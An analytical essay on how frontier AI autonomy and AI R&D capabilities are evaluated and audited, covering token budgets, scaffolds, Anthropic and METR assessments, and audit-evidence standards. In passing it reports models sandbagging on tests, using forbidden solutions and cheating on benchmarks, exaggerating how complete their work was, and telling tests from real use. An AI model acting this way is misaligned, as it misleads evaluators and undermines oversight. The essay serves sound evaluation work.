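At the frontier, a 20-fold increase in budget made the horizon seven times as long, or about 4.5 times as long for each tenfold increase. An auditor who had measured the 2-hour horizon and assumed it would grow at most 2.5-fold per tenfold increase in budget would have predicted no more than 6.6 hours at 50 million tokens, less than half the measured figure. A safety margin that allowed only a factor of two for better elicitation would also have been too small.

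McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat if the score is rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, the results at the largest budgets were mixed:

| Test | Largest budget, in tokens | Was the score still rising? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises | 50 million | Yes, for all ten models |
| The Last Ones | 100 million | For three of five models |
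| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 10 million | Yes, for all six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 30 million | For some models |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 10 million | For most newer models, but the two oldest flattened earlier |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | For one of six models, or two if told whether each answer was right |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 10 million | No, all six flattened within 16,000 tokens |

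A small gain from a larger token budget can be misleading if the budget grew only modestly. On TerminalBench, raising the budget by about a third, from the usual maximum of 7.3 million tokens to 10 million, added only 1.3 points, but at the same logarithmic rate a tenfold increase would add about 9 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points, or about one point per tenfold increase, so that curve was almost flat.

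METR also found that raising the budget of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed a preliminary measurement of its time horizon on software tasks. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by testing whether an attack succeeds. That can't be the whole explanation, since coding agents can run tests too. Still, a budget that is large enough for one domain may be too small for another.

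A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens needed to succeed rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. The variation is large, however, and the data come only from software and cybersecurity. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens.

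### One optimisation task, two verdicts

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reported that the choice of scaffold greatly affected the model's result on a test meant to help rule out autonomous AI research. The model had to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculations on a chip. Its best speed-up was 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic set the threshold at 100-fold, but also estimated how long a human expert would need for larger speed-ups.

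| Level | Standard scaffold (190-fold) | Experimental scaffold (427-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold, the formal threshold | Reached | Reached |
| 200-fold, about 8 hours of expert work | Not reached | Reached |
| 300-fold, about 40 hours of expert work | Not reached | Reached |

The model passed the threshold under both setups, so in either case the test could no longer help to rule out the capability. But an auditor asking whether the model could do a working week of this kind of optimisation would have reached opposite conclusions depending on the setup. The result with the standard scaffold suggested that the model fell just short of a day's work, while the result with the experimental scaffold was past the level for a week.

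Anthropic's staff refined the prompts in the standard setup by studying failures, and they ran each evaluation 30 times. More runs with the same scaffold would probably have produced more results near or below 190. Anthropic took the gap as a sign of "some capability overhang constrained by current tooling", meaning that the model could do more than its usual tools allowed. The figures come from one task, though, and are the best results rather than typical ones. Anthropic also found that the model had used forbidden solutions in two parts of a kernel test, so testers should read a record-breaking attempt before relying on it.

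### Remedies and their limits

A model may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform. A single cause could then produce all 600 failures, which would break the assumption of independent trials behind the statistical limits. Ordinary under-elicitation is easier to deal with, and testers have several ways to reduce it.

Evaluators can report a curve of scores at different token budgets instead of a single score. They don't have to run every task at every budget. METR, for example, took one set of long runs and counted any run still unfinished at a given number of tokens as a failure at that budget. But the curve covers only one way of spending the tokens. HealthBench had the flattest curves in the study by McFadyen and colleagues, yet when they divided the same total budget among ten separate attempts, the average success rate rose from 50% to 78%. The 78% figure counts a task as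 a success if any attempt succeeds, so a user would need some way to recognise the good answer, which a hacker usually has.

Testers can also give themselves advantages that users lack. Anthropic tested versions of Opus 4.6 without safety training, so that refusals wouldn't hide abilities, and its capability assessment used the highest score from any version. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends having a person step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being measured, such as a CAPTCHA. This is practical for a few long jobs but not for hundreds. According to the same paper, an experiment in which Anthropic's agents built a compiler cost about $20,000, and 600 jobs at that price would cost $12 million. Even well-funded testers have only a short time before release, whereas users can experiment for years.

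The EU's code of practice is meant to set a minimum standard for this effort. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the code as requiring signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to match the abilities of people who might misuse the model. An auditor could use that standard to judge whether testers tried hard enough, but it would have to rise as new techniques appear.

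If users can retrain a model, testers should retrain it before measuring its abilities. Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The retrained versions still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its "High" capability level in both fields. This is much better evidence of limited ability than a low score from the original model, but it depends on how good the training was, and it covers only two fields.

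Fine-tuning also uses up tasks. If the testers trained the system on all 600, later successes might come from memorised solutions. They could train on 300 and test on the other 300, but if the system failed all of those, the upper limit on its average success rate would be 1%, compared with 0.5% after failure on all 600. Repeatedly adjusting prompts on the same tasks carries a milder version of the memorisation risk. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, which would let an auditor see how much tuning took place.

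#### Retesting after changes

A certificate can also become outdated when the software around the model changes. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, kept one model fixed and tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding scaffold, on 50 software problems. The share of problems solved ranged from 23% to 39%, according to *Don't Blame the LLM* (2026), a summary of the study. With so few problems, some of this spread is probably chance, and there was no significant upward trend. But later releases used nearly twice as many tokens, so a system tested with a fixed token limit could look weaker after an update only because it reached the limit sooner.

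The five coding scaffolds that Ben Sghaier and colleagues examined averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. Nobody could repeat 600 week-long tasks that often. The auditor could instead require a quick check of 59 randomly chosen tasks after each important change. If the system failed them all, the auditor could be 95% confident that its success rate was still below about 5%. This check would catch a large jump in ability, but it wouldn't show that the success rate was still below 0.5%.

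In the Qwen Code releases, changes to how the scaffold communicated with the model or managed its working context were most often associated with worse results. An auditor could require a check after any such change, and after any new tool or further training. A larger budget should also trigger a check, even if the software stays the same.

### When a flat curve is enough

Suppose the testers gave the system 50 million tokens for each of the 600 week-long tasks, and it had completed none of them at 1 million, 10 million or 50 million tokens. The auditor can learn very little from this flat curve, because if a week's work takes billions of tokens, a capable system and an incapable one would both have failed every task. Completions of The Last Ones would also have looked flat at any budget below 30 million tokens.

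The testers could raise the limit to 1 billion tokens and score the milestones within each task. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's earlier study with the security company Irregular, runs limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At those prices, a billion tokens would cost roughly $200 to $1,200 per task, or $120,000 to $720,000 for the battery. That is expensive, but not unreasonable for a battery that already needs twelve years of expert time.

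Here are two invented systems that fail all 600 tasks:

| Tokens per task | Milestones reached by system A | Milestones reached by system B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 11% | 11% |
| 100 million | 12% | 24% |
| 1 billion | 12% | 38% |

System A's results might justify a provisional upper bound if the testers can show that their setup didn't cause the curve to flatten. They should read a sample of runs to see why the system stopped. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues found that more than nine in ten unsolved runs ended because the model kept repeating similar answers, not because it ran out of tokens. Raising the token limit couldn't have helped those runs, but a scaffold that prompted the model to try a different approach might have.

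The testers should therefore try system A with a second scaffold and with several shorter attempts per task. They should also fine-tune it if users will be able to. They need a positive control, such as a stronger model with the same tools and 1 billion tokens. If no available model can complete any of the tasks, the auditor can't tell whether the tasks are too hard for system A or impossible under the test conditions.

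The usual definition of a flat curve is too loose for this purpose. A system whose completion rate rose from zero to 0.9% over a tenfold increase in budget would count as flat under the one-point rule, although 0.9% is above the 0.5% limit the auditor wants to certify. So the testers need to run all 600 tasks at the largest budget, instead of running most of them at a smaller one. Trying extra configurations doesn't weaken the limit. If system A fails every task in all of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of such tasks would be solved by at least one of the tested configurations.

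The largest budget tested should also exceed what users will be able to afford while the certificate is valid. If the price of tokens falls tenfold in that time, someone who can now pay for 100 million tokens per task will be able to pay for 1 billion. If these conditions are met, the auditor could certify that system A completes fewer than 0.5% of tasks like these with up to 1 billion tokens and the tested tools and scaffolds. The bound would lapse if someone retrained the system or found a method that made the milestone curve rise again.

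System B has the same record of 600 failures, but its average milestone score rises about 13 points with each tenfold increase in budget. Some tasks are probably easier for it than others, so it might start completing the easier ones well before its average gets close to 100%. The auditor shouldn't sign an upper bound for budgets beyond 1 billion tokens, and should be reluctant to sign one even at that budget, because a slightly better scaffold could have the same effect as more tokens.

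## What happened when developers tried to rule out autonomy with tests

In February 2026, Anthropic had to make a real decision of this kind about Claude Opus 4.6. Its policy required extra safeguards for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, a level called AI R&D-4. Anthropic gave the model a battery of research and programming tasks and had set a level for each in advance. If a model stayed below those levels, the company could rule out the threshold without much further argument. These were the main results apart from the kernel task:

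| Test | Level set in advance | Opus 4.6 | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4-fold | 34-fold | Yes |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot | Score of 12 | About 21 | Yes |
| Build a scaffold that improves a weaker model | 0.9 | 0.975 | Yes |
| Forecast a time series, medium version | Error of 5.8 or less | 5.76 | Yes, once |
| Forecast a time series, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 | No |
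| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% of complex checks | 66% | No |
| Small research projects like those of Anthropic's staff | 0.6 | 0.61 | Yes |
| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified | More than 22.5 of 45 | 21.2 | No |

Anthropic concluded that the model had saturated most of its automated tests, so they no longer helped to rule out the threshold. The remaining failures were too weak as evidence to support the decision. Few entry-level AI researchers have to write a compiler. Anthropic estimated that the compiler task represented about 40 hours of expert work, but the same model had passed the 40-hour level on the kernel task with an experimental scaffold.

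The small research projects were the tests most like an entry-level researcher's job. Anthropic reasoned that a model unable to do most of them would fall short of what it expects from someone in that role, so a low score would be strong evidence of inability. Opus 4.6 scored 0.612, just over the limit, and its predecessor had scored 0.604. A score of 0.59 would have supported ruling out autonomy, but Opus 4.6's score meant only that Anthropic had to look more closely.

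### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether there was more than a 50% chance that better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the other five and reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

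Some respondents said the model had sometimes finished a week's entry-level work in less than a day, with some help from a person. They also said it lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of context in large codebases. So it could handle some long tasks, but not independently. Anthropic also found many real research tasks that the model had failed but that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. These failures are more direct evidence than the survey, though they show only what the model did with the tools it had.

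METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several problems with the survey. The lowest probability staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as below 50%, so someone who saw a 40% chance gave the same answer as someone who saw none. The survey's introduction told staff that their answers would help decide whether the model needed stricter safeguards, and one heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Based on its own experiments on programmers' productivity, METR also doubted that people could judge such questions accurately.

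Another problem was that Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied a higher risk, so the number of positive answers could only stay the same or fall. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. But one of the five people contacted had never directly answered the question, and METR objected to counting that person as a no. A more accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

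Even 16 clear answers would have been a small sample. If Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random and all had said no, as many as 17% of its technical staff could still have said yes, at 95% confidence. The survey also measured opinions about what better tools might achieve, and few respondents could have tested those opinions.

METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but it relied on evidence that appeared after the release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. Anthropic was therefore probably right, although the evidence it had presented was too weak to establish its conclusion.

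Anthropic itself was hardly confident, describing the model as being in a "gray zone". It prepared a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, as its policy would have required for a model above the threshold. It had promised such reports for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance wouldn't depend on difficult and subjective judgements of ability.

### From ruling out abilities to assessing risk

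Anthropic's rewritten policy takes this approach further. The company now publishes regular risk reports that cover all its models and their safeguards together, and a system card with each new model that explains whether it changes the overall assessment. If the safeguards for a threshold are already in place, Anthropic may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed it. For example, Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could significantly help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon, so it treated the model as if it could and applied the corresponding protections.

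A developer that does this no longer needs an inability argument for that threshold, but it does need evidence that the safeguards work. For AI research, Anthropic still argued that its models were below the threshold, though by September 2026 the threshold had changed. A model now meets it in either of two ways:

- It could replace *all* of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
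- The company's AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is automating the research.

Replacing every researcher, including the senior ones, is much harder than replacing an entry-level one, so it is easier to argue that a model can't do it. The acceleration condition concerns the company's rate of progress, which depends on staff, computing power and many models used together, so a battery run on one model can't measure it. This condition also partly addresses an objection that METR made to the February risk report, which had concentrated on full automation. If AI systems did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people only chose the research direction, progress could become much faster without full automation.

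### Outside tests without an upper bound

Meanwhile, METR was running out of hard tasks. It estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, which followed Opus 4.6, had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR said "at least" because its battery had too few tasks above 16 hours to measure longer horizons reliably. Models with true horizons of 30 and 100 hours might both complete nearly everything in the battery. The 16-hour lower bound was therefore set largely by the available tasks, and it was uncertain because the interval extended down to 8.5 hours.

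In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. It occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a separate, more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR reported that it couldn't set an upper bound with these tasks and would need to develop additional hard ones.

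It nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the mistakes and partly on signs that the model was roughly in line with earlier progress. Arguing from the trend can be reasonable, but it can miss a sudden jump in ability, which is one of the things the test is supposed to catch.

By September, outside testing had become a minor part of the assessment. METR (2026) based its view of Mythos 5.1 primarily on past trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a small number of its own tests during ten working days of access to the model. One required open-ended research and a written report, another was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly,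 and a third tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

The 212 scores covered far more than METR could have tested in ten days, but they came from Anthropic, whose model METR was assessing. METR wasn't paid for the work. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

Anthropic didn't run its old automated research tests on Mythos 5.1. Its main evidence was that staff had used the model extensively and found it was not close to replacing them. They reported that it often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and kept repeating actions that weren't working.

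Anthropic did keep one fixed test as supporting evidence. In CoBench, the model receives Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages as they stood on a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the real cause. Anthropic argues that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

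This is a better argument for inability than the compiler task offered, because finding the cause of faults is a routine part of the job. But the result also shows how a low score can mislead. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, although staff thought it was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests, as one explanation, that Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations for the same token budget. Anthropic doubts that this affected the score much, but testers could check for this sort of problem by telling the model to keep going.

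Later in September, METR (2026) used five tasks to assess Claude Opus 5.5. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR said it was not checking compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. In observations dated 23 September, METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as substantially better than Fable 5.1, the general-access version of Mythos 5.1, at work that a computer can check. It thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain.

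### Measuring the pace of research

In METR's most thorough investigation in 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. The investigation didn't depend on whether one model passed or failed a battery. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

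They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Here, a value of 1 means no change from the earlier rate of progress:

| Estimate | Rate of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
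| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |

METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower when it includes all developers. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but considered this very uncertain.

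Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors speed up their own development. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who had seen it remained unsure what it meant.

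The result differed from Anthropic's interpretation two months earlier, in September, that its recent models' scores showed a single jump with Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, notes that this interpretation was defensible based on the released models alone. Once METR added recent models that Anthropic was using internally, the pattern looked much more like a sustained acceleration. An auditor who sees only the model up for release could therefore miss stronger systems that are already speeding up the company's research.

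#### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

Anthropic treats a doubling of the rate of progress as dramatic acceleration. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly be above two, but thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

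In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Part of the difficulty is the threshold's wording. In the summary of the July policy given by Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration plausibly comes from AI rather than from more computing power. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold.

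In September, though, Anthropic had said it was looking for a sustained doubling attributable to AI. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the rate by a factor of 1.8. This would meet the threshold as Cotra reads it but fall short of Anthropic's September description. The measurements are uncertain by much more than the difference between 1.8 and 2, so METR's public figures can't show that Anthropic was still below the threshold on either reading.

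In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the US public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, so Anthropic could say this without claiming that any existing model could replace its researchers.

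#### How much faster the researchers would have to work

Cotra also estimates how much AI must be helping individual researchers if overall progress has doubled. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute. If algorithms alone account for the acceleration, they must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times as fast. Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model from economics in which the two matter equally:

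speed-up in algorithms = √(speed-up in labour × speed-up in experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows at its usual rate, its speed-up is 1, and the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithms. That makes the labour speed-up a factor of four to nine. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

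The labour factor depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. Under that assumption, the factor is about 6 for a 2.5-fold speed-up in algorithms. It would be about 4 if labour had 70% of the weight, and about 21 if labour had 30%. Staff reports are weak support for any of these numbers, because METR doubts people's ability to judge how much AI helps them.

Even so, when METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it had judged a tenfold speed-up at OpenAI unlikely. That forecast covered a different company from Cotra's estimate and ended in April 2026, so her estimate doesn't refute it. But an auditor who had signed a certificate based on the forecast would have needed to revisit the certificate within the year.

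### OpenAI and Google

Evidence about OpenAI's models has changed similarly. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could still use a time-horizon measurement to argue for an upper bound. Cheating made the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol much harder to interpret. By November 2026, the most useful public evidence was OpenAI's own record of how often its agents completed research tasks.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement if it had the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model's task completion rate isn't enough to determine whether it meets this threshold. An agent that fails half its assignments could still save a researcher a lot of time if its failures are easy to spot and have minor consequences, but it could waste a lot of time if they aren't easy to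 spot or have serious consequences.

Google reached a more reassuring conclusion in its report on Gemini 4 Argon, finding no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Like Anthropic's conclusion about its rate of progress, this is a claim about research inside the company, so outsiders would need internal data to check it.

The companies' conclusions are hard to compare because each company assesses something different. Suppose agents did half of every researcher's programming, but the researchers spent the time saved waiting for computing power to run experiments. Each researcher would have something like a capable assistant, which could be enough for OpenAI's threshold. But the pace of progress might hardly change, in which case the company would not meet Anthropic's acceleration condition, and Google could accurately report no significant end-to-end acceleration.

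### Whether a battery has cleared the wrong system

Anthropic's battery stopped supporting an upper bound because Opus 4.6 passed most of it. METR's hardest tasks failed to provide one for Mythos 5 for much the same reason. Developers can easily notice this kind of failure from the high scores. They then know that the tests no longer rule anything out, and can look for other evidence or add safeguards.

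It would be more dangerous if a developer released a system because it scored low and someone later discovered that it had the ability all along. There is no publicly known case in which a battery wrongly cleared a general-purpose system of broad autonomy. The nearest example is probably Anthropic's claim in August that its research was not yet twice as fast. However, that claim rested on internal measures of progress, not on tests the system had failed, and METR found only that the company had plausibly crossed its threshold.

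The hard problems from SWE-bench Verified were meant to test whether a model could reliably do most software tasks that take an entry-level engineer two to eight hours. Opus 4.6 missed the required score by little more than one problem out of 45. Yet in METR's measurements it succeeded about half the time on tasks of about 12 hours, so it would probably have completed most of the shorter ones. Flawed problems may explain part of the shortfall, since OpenAI's audit found flaws in many of the problems its models struggled with. The low score did no harm because Anthropic had already put the safeguards for that level of ability in place. A developer that relied on this benchmark alone might have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the ability.

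The lack of known errors is only weak evidence that batteries are reliable. Even if developers had cleared ten models this way and been right every time, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate would be 26%. The earliest models were also so far below any dangerous level that almost any test would have cleared them correctly, so success with them is little evidence that batteries work for models near a threshold.

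A wrong clearance could also go unnoticed. To expose the mistake after release, someone would have to elicit the ability that the tests missed, recognise what it meant and report it, and developers often replace a model within months. People used Opus 4.6 publicly for long enough to provide some check on Anthropic's decision. A model that a company uses only internally gets no such public check, even if it is more capable than anything the company has released.

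## What auditors and regulators can accept as evidence

When a company clears a model for internal use, outsiders may never see the evidence. Financial auditors have a similar problem, since most of the records they need belong to the company they are auditing. Their rules set standards that evidence must meet before they sign a conclusion based on it, though the rules don't cover how to test an AI system.

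### What makes evidence adequate

In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council's (FRC) *ISA (UK) 500* (2020) requires auditors to obtain evidence that is sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, which combines relevance (whether it bears on the claim) with reliability (whether the auditor can trust it). The FRC warns that more evidence may not compensate for poor quality. For example, running another 600 tasks with the same bad scaffold would increase the quantity of evidence but not its quality.

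Auditors need more or better evidence when the risk of error is higher, and they can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much better it has to be. Suppose that a system without the ability being tested always fails, and that the auditor wants at most a 5% risk that a system that fails has the ability anyway. If a weak model has a 20% chance of having the ability before testing, the battery can miss the ability in up to 21% of the cases where it is present. If a stronger model has a 50% chance, the battery can miss it in only about 5% of those cases. The same battery could therefore be adequate for one model and inadequate for its successor, even if both fail every task.

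In the FRC's account, the relevance of evidence can depend on the direction of testing. An auditor can check the debts in a company's books to find out whether it has overstated them. This check won't reveal debts that the company left out, so the auditor looks at unpaid invoices and later payments. A test battery has the same limitation. Checking a developer's list of passed tasks can show that it overstated the system's ability. To find out whether it understated the ability, the auditor has to look elsewhere, for instance at records of what the developer's own staff have got the system to do.

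The FRC warns that asking knowledgeable people isn't ordinarily enough, by itself, to show that accounts contain no serious error. Anthropic's survey of 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6 was evidence of this kind. The FRC also warns that staff may carry out a procedure differently when an auditor is watching. This warning applies to AI testing too. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

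### Who ran the battery

Auditors generally trust evidence more if it comes from outside the company, and more still if they obtained it themselves. If the company produced it, they have to check that it is accurate, complete and detailed enough for their purposes.

Completeness is the hardest of these to check for a battery. Suppose a developer reports 600 failures but leaves out three successes, and the auditor reruns 60 of the battery's tasks, chosen at random. Even if the system always repeats its successes, the auditor has only a 27% chance of finding any of the three. Including them would raise the upper limit on the average success rate from 0.5% to 1.3%. So besides rerunning tasks, the auditor needs a record of every run, preferably from software that the developer can't edit.

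An outsider's battery avoids this problem but may be less effective at eliciting what the model can do. The FRC notes that an independent source can be unreliable if it isn't knowledgeable. The developer usually knows best how to get good performance from its model, and poor elicitation makes a system look safer than it is.

| | Battery run by the developer | Battery run by an outsider |
|---|---|---|
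| Sufficient? | The developer can usually afford many tasks and large budgets | Short access may limit the outsider to a few tasks |
| Relevant? | The developer may choose tasks that its model is bad at | The outsider can draw tasks at random, but may not know how people use the model |
| Reliable? | Good knowledge of the model, but little reason to look for faults that lower its score | No stake in a low score, but possibly weaker elicitation |
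| Independent? | No, though an auditor can rerun part of it | Depends on who pays, who controls access and who can edit the report |

The best arrangement is probably for an outsider to choose the tasks, keep them secret and grade the results, while the developer's engineers try to make the system succeed. The outsider would have to make sure the engineers were really trying, perhaps by offering them a bonus for each success.

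An evaluator's independence is also a matter of degree. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies have given it access and tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering. A company could end that support if it disliked a report. For its eleven-week investigation at Anthropic, METR agreed that the company could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

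Keeping the test data secret helps with only part of the problem. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme in which NIST tests models on data they haven't seen, which prevents developers from raising scores by training on the answers. But someone certifying that a system lacks an ability is more worried about scores that are too low, and secret tasks can still produce those if they have faulty graders or inadequate budgets.

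### Reasonable and limited assurance

An auditor who gives reasonable assurance, as in a full audit of company accounts, has reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion to what the FRC calls "an acceptably low level". The auditor states the conclusion positively, for instance that the accounts give a true and fair view. Limited assurance involves less work and leaves more risk. In a limited assurance report under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than past accounts, the auditor states only that they found nothing to suggest that the claim is wrong.

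The standards don't attach a probability to either level of assurance, because the acceptable risk is a matter of professional judgement. If an auditor accepted a 15% remaining risk for limited assurance, the testers of the stronger model could miss the ability about 18% of the time, instead of 5%.

For the 600 failures, the two kinds of conclusion might read as follows:

- Reasonable assurance: "The system completes fewer than 0.5% of tasks of this kind under the test conditions."
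- Limited assurance: "Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the system can work independently for a week."

The second statement is much broader than the first, though it sounds more modest. Readers also learn little from it unless the auditor searched hard, because an auditor who ran one task with a bad prompt could sign it too. Even at a lower level of assurance, the battery doesn't support the ceiling claim that nobody could get the system to succeed.

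*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a finer scale of four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest involves audits of a system over a limited period, and the highest involves continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. This scale suits autonomy better than the accountants' two levels, because an auditor's access largely determines which explanations for a low score they can rule out. METR's ten working days with Claude Mythos 5.1 would rank near the bottom.

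Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan that would go further by embedding evaluators from several outside organisations in the company, with access to systems and data comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor how much of the company's research is done by AI. An embedded evaluator could notice an employee using a model to do a week's work even though the model had failed every week-long test. But people who work inside a company for a long time may come to share its assumptions, which is one reason financial audit firms rotate their partners.

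### European law

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that line, using seven criteria in Annex XIII:

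- the number of parameters (the values that training sets)
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of computation used in training
- the types of input and output, such as text or images
- benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including how many tasks it can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its level of autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use
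- its reach in the EU market, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

Autonomy is therefore one consideration within one of the seven criteria. Even if a provider proved that its model can't work alone, the Commission could designate it for other reasons, such as its reach.

A provider whose model passes the computation threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the provider doesn't substantiate its arguments, the Commission rejects them and the model stays in the systemic-risk class. If the Commission has designated a model by decision, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give objective, detailed and new reasons.

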